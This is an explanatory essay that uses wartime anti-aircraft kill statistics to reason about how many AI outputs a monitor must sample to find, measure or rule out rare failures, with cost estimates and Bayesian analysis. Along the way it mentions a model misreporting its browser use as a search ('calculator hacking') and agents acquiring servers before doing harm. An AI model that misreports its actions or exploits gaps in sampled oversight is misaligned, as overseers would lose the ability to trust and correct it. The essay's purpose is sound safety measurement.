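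One reason is that many fuzes failed. The Navy assumed a 65% success rate when it calculated the shell's lethal area, and that alone reduces the ideal gain from 31 to about 20.

Another is that the sharp lethal radius underestimates how effective time-fuzed shells were. Fragments from a burst 20 or 30 metres away could bring down an aircraft, so a time-fuzed shell did not have to be as accurate as the model assumes. Kent's count of fragments implied a lethal radius of about 31 metres for a 105 mm shell. With that radius and the same errors, the gain is only 9, or about 6 after allowing for fuzes that failed.

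The new fuze also did not always burst the shell where it would do the most damage. An aircraft up to 100 feet away could set off the latest naval version, but the Navy put the lethal area against a twin-engined bomber, seen head-on, at 3,900 square feet, equal to a circle with a radius of about 35 feet. Many shells that burst near the 100-foot limit must have left the aircraft flying.

Finally, the error along the line of fire was often far less than 150 metres, because ships commonly fired at approaching aircraft and measured the range by radar. If the lethal radius is 9 metres, an error of about 14 metres along the line of fire is enough to produce a gain of three. These corrections overlap and rely on rough inputs, so multiplying them together wouldn't give a precise prediction. But they show that a recorded gain of three to five is compatible with the geometry.

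The recorded gain is also uncertain. The Navy's totals for the war were 654 rounds per kill with ordinary 5-inch shells and 340 with proximity fuzes, a factor of only 1.9. The factor was 3.3 in 1943, 2.8 in 1944 and 1.7 in 1945. The ratio of the totals probably understates the fuze's advantage, because the fast carrier force fired a high percentage of proximity-fuzed shells when it opened fire at 12,000 yards or more, and those shots were harder than average. The Navy's estimate of a threefold gain came from operational analysis, which may have allowed for such differences.

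### The flying bombs

The new fuze had its most striking results against the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft that carried nearly a ton of explosive. Germany began launching V-1s at London in June 1944. In the first weeks British guns destroyed fewer than 10% of the V-1s they fired at, although the aircraft took no evasive action.

Part of the trouble was that the V-1s flew at only 2,000 to 3,000 feet, so they crossed the sky too fast for crews turning mobile 3.7-inch guns by hand. The British had also put their radar in hollows to protect it from jamming, which never came, and the surrounding ground limited what it could detect. Fighters chasing V-1s sometimes strayed into the gunners' line of fire.

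On 13 July Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, ordered the guns to move to the south coast. The heavy guns were in place within four days. There they had a clear view over the sea and a zone that fighters had to avoid. Over the following weeks they received more powered mountings, better predictors, proximity fuzes and the American SCR-584 radar, which could follow a target automatically.

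According to Alexander, the share of engaged V-1s that the guns destroyed rose to 17% after the move and then, week by week, to 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74%. The powered 3.7-inch guns needed 100 to 150 rounds per kill, down from 600 with the older fuzes and radar.

Alexander cites a British wartime analysis that put the new fuze at seven times as lethal to V-1s as the time fuze it replaced. But the drop from 600 rounds to between 100 and 150 is only a factor of four to six, and it includes the effect of everything else that changed. If the fuze was seven times as lethal and between half and five-sixths of the shells carried it, it would account for the entire improvement, with no contribution from the radar, the predictors or the coastal sites. Either many of the shells still had old fuzes, or the factor of seven comes from better conditions than the guns usually had.

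Antwerp gives a somewhat cleaner comparison. Germany bombarded the Belgian port with V-1s from October 1944 to March 1945. The defenders used SCR-584 radar and a modern predictor, but did not introduce the proximity fuze until January. Backus (1971), in *The Defense of Antwerp Against the V-1 Missile*, found that the number of 90 mm shells per V-1 destroyed fell sharply in February and March, as commanders relaxed restrictions on the new fuze. Backus considers the fuze the main cause, though the defenders had also gained experience and improved the layout of their guns.

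The target itself made a large difference. A V-1 held a constant heading, speed and height, and predictors aimed the guns on the assumption that every aircraft would do so. Antwerp's guns destroyed 70% of the threatening V-1s they engaged. At Okinawa and at the Rhine bridge at Remagen, guns with similar equipment brought down only about a quarter of the attacking aircraft, whose pilots could manoeuvre. The V-1 was easier to shoot down even though it was small and tough. Backus describes some that righted themselves and flew on after shell bursts had turned them over. The figure of 100 to 150 rounds per kill therefore can't be applied to bombers, even for the same guns with the same fuzes.

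### Claims and wrecks

An army could count its shells fairly accurately from its stores, but gunners often had to guess whether an aircraft that dived into cloud or flew off trailing smoke had crashed.

Gunners usually overestimated how many aircraft they had shot down. In April 1942 the British defenders of Malta claimed 102 aircraft, but the correct number was probably about 37. If gunners who reported 4,000 rounds per claim exaggerated as much, the true figure would be about 11,000 rounds per kill. After the German attack on Allied airfields on 1 January 1945, Allied gunners had 185 confirmed claims and another 209 awaiting confirmation. The Allies credited the guns with 80 aircraft, based on the wrecks in territory they held. Some aircraft may have crashed elsewhere, so 80 is a minimum, but it is less than half of even the confirmed claims.

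Pilots exaggerated too, especially in heavy fighting. Hansard's *Battle of Britain Enemy Losses* compares the RAF's 1940 estimates of German aircraft destroyed with German records. In the first four weeks, the RAF estimated 188 and the German records show 192. From 8 August to 30 September, the estimates total 2,244 and the German records show 1,243. These figures cover fighters as well as guns, so they show how inaccurate claims could be but can't be used to correct the gunners' totals.

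Patrick Blackett, a physicist who advised Pile's command during the night raids, found a way to detect the bias using the British figures themselves. He recalled in *Studies of War* (1962) that coastal batteries seemed to need only about half as many "rounds per bird" as inland ones. He looked for an explanation in their equipment, their training and the way the bombers flew, and found none. The real difference was that only inland claims could be checked. Searchers looked for the wreck and disallowed the claim if they found nothing, but they could not do this for an aircraft that had supposedly fallen into the sea. The coastal gunners were no more accurate than the inland ones, and about half of the aircraft they claimed had not come down.

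Kill counts could also be too low. The US Navy estimated from its own losses that about 30% of aircraft lost to guns crashed on the way home or were beyond repair when they landed. If the same share applied to enemy aircraft lost to Navy guns, 654 rounds per observed kill would become about 460 rounds per aircraft lost. This correction does not apply to suicide attacks, because those aircraft were not meant to return.

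The definition of a kill also matters. *Guns Against Planes*, a review of Pile's memoirs, mentions 8,326 rounds that destroyed two German aircraft and damaged two others. That is 4,163 rounds per aircraft destroyed, or 2,082 if the damaged ones count. With so few aircraft, one lucky shot would also have changed the ratio considerably.

Poor reporting could make a weapon look better than its rivals. The Navy's 3-inch gun was recorded as using 338 rounds per kill, slightly fewer than the 5-inch gun with proximity fuzes. The Navy dismissed the number as a "statistical casualty" of poor reporting by ships.

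Overclaiming distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure. If British gunners claimed twice as many aircraft as they destroyed throughout the winter of 1940, the true figures would be 60,000 rounds per kill in September and about 8,200 in January, still a sevenfold improvement. Overclaiming could explain the whole improvement only if the gunners exaggerated seven times as much in January as in September. Smaller differences are much less reliable. The Germans' 2,800 rounds per kill early in the war and the British 4,087 in January 1941 are close enough that different rules for confirming a kill could account for the gap.

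## How many outputs must be inspected to find a rare failure?

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, a monitor must read about 3/*p* outputs, where *p* is the failure rate. If 1 output in 16,000 fails, which matches the rate of kills per round for the older 88 mm guns in 1944, the monitor must read about 48,000 outputs. If 1 in 10 million fails, it must read about 30 million.

These numbers come from solving the at-least-one formula for *n*. Let *C* be the confidence, meaning the chance of finding at least one failure that the monitor needs to reach. Then (1 − *p*)^*n* must equal 1 − *C*, and taking logarithms gives

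*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, this is very nearly −ln(1 − *C*)/*p*. At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, which rounds to the 3 in 3/*p*. The table below rounds to two figures and assumes the monitor recognises every failure it reads.

| Failure rate | Outputs for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
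| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 460 million |

Finding a failure that is ten times as rare requires reading ten times as many outputs. Raising the confidence of finding one from 95% to 99% requires reading only 54% more, at any failure rate.

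### Why the sample has to be random

The formula works if the monitor picks outputs at random from all the traffic it is supposed to cover. Gunners could not sample this way, so a cloudy day could spoil all their shots together. When a monitor draws at random from a month of outputs, each draw has the same chance of landing on a failure, even if every failure happened on one afternoon. This is not true of a monitor that reads the first 100,000 outputs on a Monday morning.

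Random sampling also allows for prompts that differ in their elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to a given prompt shows the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version of the at-least-one formula for a fixed list of prompts, with a separate probability for each. If the monitor instead draws prompts and their outputs at random from a very large stream of traffic, the simple formula holds, because every draw has the same chance *p* of being a failure, where *p* is the average elicitation probability.

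### What tests of realistic size can find

Safety tests are usually far too small to find failures as rare as those in the lower rows of the table. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A test of 1,000 outputs has at least a 95% chance of finding a failure only if the failure rate is about 1 in 330 or higher.

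Sampling more answers per request can reveal failures that a single answer misses, and can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. They first took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of answers per request passed 1,000, and then looked less safe.

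OpenAI has tried sampling on a larger scale, using a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The method takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then check the new replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases.

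Before checking the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in at least 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, which they considered the lowest rate they could detect. For that rate, about 1 in 33,000, the 3/*p* rule gives a sample of 100,000 outputs. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The company adds that a million-sample run is unlikely to discover a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the formula, the chance is 9.5%.

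Anyone planning such a sample has to guess *p* first, and the guess can be badly wrong. One behaviour in the study was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, a monitor would need to read about 176,000 outputs at the predicted rate but only 8,500 at the actual rate. Guessing too low would only have wasted effort here, whereas guessing too high makes the sample too small. If the two rates had been reversed, a monitor who read 8,500 outputs would have had only a 13% chance of finding a case.

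### Finding one failure, measuring the rate and catching them all

A developer needs only one example to discover that a kind of failure exists, and can then study it, search for similar ones and try to change the model. Catching every instance is harder, because any failure the monitor doesn't read goes unnoticed.

Suppose the monitor reads a randomly chosen fraction *f* of all outputs, called the sampling fraction. Each failure has a chance *f* of being read, so on average the monitor catches a fraction *f* of the failures. To catch 95% of them on average, it has to read 95% of the outputs, whether failures occur once in a thousand outputs or once in a hundred million. The failure rate makes no difference because the monitor cannot identify failures before reading them.

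Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes more samples than finding a single failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate the sample needed for a model that fails once in 100,000 attempts. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of samples. Reducing it to one in a million, a tenth of the failure rate, takes about 10 million samples. Finding at least one failure with 95% confidence takes about 300,000.

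A sample of 10 million would contain about 100 failures, and the number of failures determines the precision of the estimate. If the sample contains *k* failures, the relative error is about 1/√*k*, so 100 failures give an error of 10%, and a single failure gives an error as large as the estimate. In their experiments on mathematics questions, Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each question but had to leave out some combinations of model and question because they saw too few failures to estimate a rate.

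For a service that produces a billion outputs a day, the three jobs compare as follows.

| Failure rate | Find one, with 95% confidence | Measure the rate, with a 10% standard error | Catch 95% of a day's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 950 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 950 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | 950 million |

Catching every instance of a common failure requires inspecting several hundred thousand times as many outputs as finding the first one. This ratio falls as failures become rarer, to about 30 when they occur once in 10 million outputs.

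### How many failures happen before the first discovery

In the last row of that table, a billion outputs a day at a failure rate of 1 in 10 million means an average of 100 failures a day. If the monitor samples 1% of outputs, it reads 10 million a day and, on average, finds one failure and misses the other 99. If it samples 0.01%, it reads 100,000 a day and finds an average of one failure every 100 days, while about 10,000 occur in that time.

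In both cases, the average number of failures up to and including the first one in the sample is 1/*f*. To see why, number the failures in the order they happen. The monitor reads the first with chance *f*, and in that case the count stops at one. Otherwise one failure has gone by and the monitor is back where it started, with the same average wait still ahead of it. If *E* is the average count, then

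*E* = 1 + (1 − *f*)*E*

which gives *E* = 1/*f*.

This calculation does not depend on the failure rate, which affects only how long the monitor takes to find its first failure. On average, the service produces 1/(*fp*) outputs before that happens. If the failure were a thousand times as rare, at 1 in 10 billion, a monitor that samples 1% of outputs would take an average of 1,000 days instead of one, but about 100 failures would still have happened by then.

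The count varies widely around its average, as the number of shells per kill did. A monitor that samples 1% of outputs has an even chance of finding a failure by the time 69 have occurred, but a 5% chance of having found none after about 300.

If traffic grows and the monitor does not, more failures occur before the first one is found. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million outputs a day while the service grows from one billion outputs a day to four billion. The sampling fraction falls from 1% to 0.25%, so the average number of failures up to and including the first one found rises from 100 to 400. The average wait is still one day, because the monitor reads as many outputs as before, so a company that tracked only the time to discovery would miss the increase.

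### When the first instance matters

If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, 100 instances before discovery may be acceptable because they do little harm. If each instance does harm *h*, the average total harm up to the first discovery is *h*/*f*. A company that can tolerate the harm of at most ten instances needs to sample at least 10% of its outputs to stay within that limit on average.

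No sampling fraction is enough when a single failure is intolerable, such as an answer that gives someone the missing step in making a biological weapon. A monitor that samples 1% of outputs has a 1% chance of reading the first failure. Sampling 95% raises that chance to 95%, but the monitor may still read the answer after the user has received it. To prevent the harm, the monitor has to read the output before delivery and block it. Randomly sampling delivered outputs can still reveal a severe failure afterwards and help prevent later ones.

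Even the 1/*f* figure is too low, because it leaves out the failures that occur after the monitor reads the first one, while someone confirms the finding and changes the model. At 100 failures a day, a week's delay adds 700, seven times the 1/*f* figure of 100 for a 1% sample.

Testing before release avoids this problem, because nobody receives the outputs. In OpenAI's simulations, the new replies go only to graders. When the company simulated coding agents, it had another model imitate the agents' tools, partly because real tools could have been dangerous. A failure in such a test does no harm, even if it appears late in the sample. But sampling alone still requires 30 million outputs for a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in ten million.

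### Reading a finite batch

A different formula applies when the monitor reads a large part of a fixed batch without repeats. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 outputs is a failure. The earlier formula gives 2,995 inspections for 95% confidence, but reading all 1,000 would be certain to find the failure. Reading 950 is enough for 95% confidence, because the failure is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch.

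If the batch contains *D* failures and the auditor reads a fraction *f* of it, each failure has a chance 1 − *f* of being in the unread part. The chance that all of them are there is about (1 − *f*)^*D*, so

chance of at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*D*

If 3 of 1,000 outputs are failures, the auditor needs to read 631 for 95% confidence, while the earlier formula gives 998. If 100 of a billion outputs are failures, the auditor needs to read 29.5 million, and the earlier formula gives 30 million, a difference of only 1.5%. The correction is therefore negligible when the sample is a small part of the batch. The earlier formula overstates the required reading by about 5% when the sample is a tenth of the batch, and by 39% when it is half.

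This correction applies to questions about the batch itself, such as whether these 1,000 outputs include a failure. A developer more often wants to know about the model, which will produce many more outputs. The original formula still applies to that question, even if the auditor reads the whole batch, because the batch is only a sample of the model's outputs.

### How many outputs there are

A billion outputs a day is a modest figure for the largest services. Samaa TV reported that OpenAI said in August 2025 that daily messages had passed three billion, two months after the count of 2.6 billion on ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI expected to reach 700 million weekly users at the time, which works out to a little over four messages a day per user. At that rate, a billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day.

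That last number is only a rough estimate for 2026. CTV News reported that the billion users OpenAI announced in July include people who use its programming agent Codex and ChatGPT Work, and the company may not have counted active users in the same way. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers consumer messages up to September 2026, shows what people use ChatGPT for and how countries rank, but not the total number of messages.

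Google publishes a more recent measure of volume in tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read and write. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the interfaces through which other companies' software uses Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. The newer rate is about 46 trillion tokens a day. That would be 4.6 billion outputs a day if an average request and its answer together took 10,000 tokens, or 46 billion if they took 1,000.

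At that rate of growth, if a monitor read the same number of tokens in both years, its sampling fraction would fall to less than a quarter of its original value. By the 1/*f* rule, more than four times as many failures would occur, on average, before the monitor found one.

### What it costs to read them

Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model released in October 2026, costs $2 per million tokens, according to Rijo. If an output, its prompt and the monitor's instructions total 1,000 tokens, reading them costs a fifth of a cent.

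The cost of a human reader depends on wages and reading speed. Suppose a person takes two minutes to read and judge an output and costs an employer $30 an hour. Each output then costs $1 to check, 500 times the model's cost.

| Task | Outputs read | With a model at $0.002 | With a person at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a 1 in 1,000 failure (95%) | 3,000 | $6 | $3,000 |
| Find a 1 in 100,000 failure (95%) | 300,000 | $600 | $300,000 |
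| Find a 1 in 10 million failure (95%) | 30 million | $60,000 | $30 million |
| Catch 95% of failures among a billion outputs | 950 million | $1.9 million | $950 million |

People can affordably find failures that occur once in a few thousand outputs. Finding one that occurs once in 10 million would take a million hours of human reading, or about 500 people working full time for a year. A model could do the same reading for $60,000, which a large company could easily afford. The biggest companies could even afford to have a model read nearly every output, though this would cost $1.9 million a day, or almost $700 million a year.

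The model's true cost could be several times higher. Providers generally charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads, so a monitor that reasons at length before each verdict costs more than one that answers yes or no. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, as their grader and set it to high effort. They also tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, each with its own grading instructions. If a monitor reads every output 20 times, once for each kind, the search costs $1.2 million instead of $60,000. A smaller model would cost less but might recognise fewer failures.

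Agents raise the cost further because the natural unit to inspect is a trajectory, the full record of one task. OpenAI notes that a single trajectory can depend on hundreds of tool calls, such as running a program or searching for a file. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*, agentic work through Codex accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens "across the company", which probably refers to use by OpenAI's own staff. If a trajectory is 100,000 tokens long, reading it costs 20 cents at Argon's price, and finding a failure that occurs in one in ten million trajectories costs $6 million instead of $60,000.

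## What does a sample with no failures show?

A sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. For a sample of *n* outputs, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. A developer who reads 30,000 outputs and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The limit comes from the same equation as the sample sizes, solved this time for *p*. The chance of a clean sample, (1 − *p*)^*n*, shrinks as *p* rises, and it reaches 5% when

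*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster with it. They apply it to samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives a limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

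A short test provides little information about the chance of a rare event. If a six-gun battery fired 270 shells in three minutes without a kill, its crew could conclude only that each shell's chance of a kill was below about 1 in 90. At 16,000 rounds per kill, the true chance was almost 180 times smaller than that limit.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that 95% of the limits people might calculate this way would lie above the true rate, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the 3/*n* calculated from a particular sample.

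Suppose a company tests 100 models on 3,000 outputs each, and every model has a failure rate of 1 in 950. About four models will show no failures, and the company will calculate an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 for each of them, which is too low. The other 96 or so will show failures and get limits above the true rate, so the method is wrong only about 4% of the time, which is within its stated error rate. But someone who saw only the results with no failures would see only limits that are too low.

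The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the method to samples that contain failures. If a sample contains *x* failures, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which a sample of that size would have a 2.5% chance of containing *x* or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing *x* or more. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the true binomial probabilities and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the chance that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully.

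If a sample of *n* outputs has no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n*. This is higher than the limit from the rule of three because the interval splits the 5% risk of error between its two ends. Someone who needs only an upper limit on the rate can put the whole 5% at the upper end and use 3/*n*.

When a sample contains no failures, the lower end of the interval for the failure rate is always zero. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing words. At 0.7 they found no harmful answers, so the lower end stayed at zero. At 1.0 they found four, and the interval jumped each time one appeared.

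### After the first failure

The interval is still very wide after a single failure. The table gives 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the rate of a rare failure, based on a sample of *n* outputs.

| Failures found | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7/*n* | – |
| 1 | 0.025/*n* | 5.6/*n* | 220 |
| 10 | 4.8/*n* | 18.4/*n* | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81/*n* | 122/*n* | 1.5 |

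The last row has the 100 failures needed for a 10% standard error, which take about 100/*p* outputs to collect.

Small tests can therefore hide real differences between models. Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614% for two models on one family of mathematics questions, using the majority vote of 16 answers from each model. A test of 1,000 questions would have a 78% chance of finding no failures in the first model and a 54% chance of finding none in the second. Ordinary sampling would require about 390,000 questions for the first model and 160,000 for the second to estimate each failure rate with a standard error of 10% of the rate.

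### From the test to deployment

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models by the average number of failures expected in deployment, calculated from each model's estimated failure rate. After a clean test that estimate is zero, so the calculation predicts no failures. But a million clean outputs are compatible with a rate as high as the upper limit of 3 in a million, which would produce 3,000 failures in the next billion outputs.

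Another approach is to calculate the chance that the next *m* outputs will all be clean. This requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about *p* before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A clean test of *n* outputs makes each rate less plausible in proportion to (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the distribution after the test has the density (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*. For any given rate, the next *m* outputs are all clean with chance (1 − *p*)^*m*. Averaging that over the new distribution gives

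chance that the next *m* are clean = ∫₀¹ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million clean outputs, the chance that the next million are clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next billion are clean is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of no failures, the clean test must have 19 times as many outputs as the period it covers. A service that produces a billion outputs a day would need 19 billion clean test outputs for a 95% chance of one clean day. Having a model read them at a fifth of a cent each would cost $38 million.

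Littlewood and Wright did this calculation for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands (simulated emergencies) without a failure give 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But the chance of no failures is 99% for only the next 46 demands, and 82% for the next 1,000.

### How much the prior matters

The uniform prior is a strange description of what anyone believes about a modern AI model. Before the test, it implies an expected failure rate of 50% and only a one-in-a-billion chance that the rate is below one in a billion.

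A developer with more confidence in the model could choose a prior whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1), where a smaller *a* puts more weight on very low failure rates. The uniform prior is the case *a* = 1. After a long test with *n* clean outputs, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is about (*n*/(*n* + *m*))^*a*. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) derives a matching formula for hours of operation. The table shows the results after a million clean outputs.

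| *a* | Chance, before the test, of a rate below 1 in a billion | Next million clean | Next billion clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 71% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 8 | 93% | 50% |

After a million outputs with no failures, a developer could put the chance of no failures in the next billion at 0.1% or at 50%, depending on what they believed before the test. The estimates differ less for the next million outputs, because the test covered a similar number.

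No prior is neutral enough to settle what a sample with no failures shows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when a sample contains no events, and recommends a prior that uses all the available information. It adds that using a 95% upper limit in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. For example, if one model has passed 1,000 tests and another a million, their upper limits differ by a factor of a thousand even if the models are equally safe. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale, because the rule of three can overstate how common some of them are, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

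### Why testing alone runs out

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

With no prior belief about the software, a test of *t* hours without a failure gives an even chance of another *t* hours without one. Engineers would therefore need to test the software for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure.

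A strong prior allows a shorter test only because the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have believed before the test that the chance was about 46%, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

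They then looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong prior, and found each kind limited. If a development method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a backup version adds less protection than it would if the versions failed independently. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the program's real surroundings. Combining the evidence helped, but not enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. One alternative was to design the wider system so that it did not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical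 software failed less than once in 10,000 demands.

In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic argument but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging results could be trusted. The same applies to AI models. Reading a billion outputs would cost about $2 million at the price used earlier, and is far more practical than flying a billion hours. But if the monitor misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test doubles to 6/*n*.

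### Adding other evidence

Bertolino and Strigini (1998) described two camps in the debate over critical software. The "statistical" camp wanted claims to rest on realistic tests or actual use, while the "perfectionist" camp wanted convincing signs that the software had no defects. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combined the two approaches. Their prior gives some probability *P* that the software has no faults and so will never fail.

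Suppose *P* is 50% and, if failures are possible, every failure rate is equally likely. After a million clean outputs, the chance that the next billion are clean is over 99.999%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior alone. This confidence depends on the uniform part of the prior, which treats any failure that exists as probably common, so a million clean outputs seem to rule failures out. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of such a prior deceptive, because it looks pessimistic before the test but leads to optimistic conclusions afterwards.

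They guard against this by using the least favourable failure rate. Suppose the rate is either zero, with probability *P*, or some value *q*. After *n* clean outputs,

chance that the next *m* are clean = (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*)

A large *q* would almost certainly have caused a failure in the test, and a tiny *q* will probably cause none in the next *m* outputs. The chance of no failures in those *m* outputs is therefore lowest for some value of *q* in between, and Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other prior with the same *P* makes it lower.

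With *P* at 50% and a million clean outputs, the worst case for the next million is a failure rate of about 1 in 1.1 million, and the chance that all of them are clean is 83%. For the next billion, the worst case is a rate of about 1 in 130 million. A system with that rate would probably pass the million tests, but would average seven or eight failures in a billion outputs. The chance of a clean billion is then 50.2%, so the million tests have added almost nothing to the original 50%.

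The method is most useful for simple programs that might have no faults. Even for those, Strigini and Povyakalo concede that few organisations have the records to justify a value of *P*. The method is harder to apply to a language model, because its words are sampled at random and, as Nazeri and colleagues note, its chance of giving a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for a rate that is only close to zero, which is easier to believe, but the developer still needs evidence that it is close enough.

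The calculations so far also assume that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) avoid this assumption by including the assessor's doubts about independence when they calculate cautious limits after tests with no failures.

### Confirming a repair

A developer who finds a failure and changes the model needs a new sample with no failures to show that the change worked. Earlier failure-free outputs don't count toward that sample, because they came from the model before the change.

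Suppose the failure occurred once in 100,000 outputs. If the repair did nothing, a new sample of 100,000 would still have a 37% chance of containing no failures. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of 300,000, or 3/*p* for a failure rate of *p*. To show that the repair made the failure at least ten times as rare, the developer needs 3 million outputs with no failures.

Repeated attempts weaken the test, because a faulty system will eventually pass if it is tested often enough. If a developer tries ten useless repairs and checks each with a new sample of 300,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Littlewood and Wright raised the same objection to a proposal to require the repaired reactor software to pass exactly the same test as the original version.

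They proposed that the length of the next test should depend on when the software failed. If the original test required 4,602 demands without a failure, software that fails on the first demand must pass another 6,634 after it is repaired. A failure on the 1,000th demand requires 5,635 more, and a failure on the last demand only 2,033. An early failure suggests poor software, so it takes more good results to outweigh it. If the requirement instead concerns the chance of no failures over a given number of future demands, the second test is always longer than the first.

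These rules don't count the repair as an improvement, but they also assume that it did no harm. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a repair could introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Retraining a language model can change its answers to unrelated prompts, so the new sample should cover more than the failure that led to the repair.

Repairs also bring smaller gains as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from debugging a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The most common faults tend to appear first, so removing each of the rare ones that remain improves the system less.

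### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent may need to complete several steps, such as setting up its own servers, before it can do serious harm. Testers rarely see it complete the whole task, so they may divide the task into milestones and run the agent several times from the start of each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time.

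In the model, the agent must pass *k* milestones in order and has a budget of *B* attempts. A successful attempt at the next milestone moves the agent forward, and a failure sends it back to its last checkpoint. At one extreme there are no checkpoints, so every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. At the other, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

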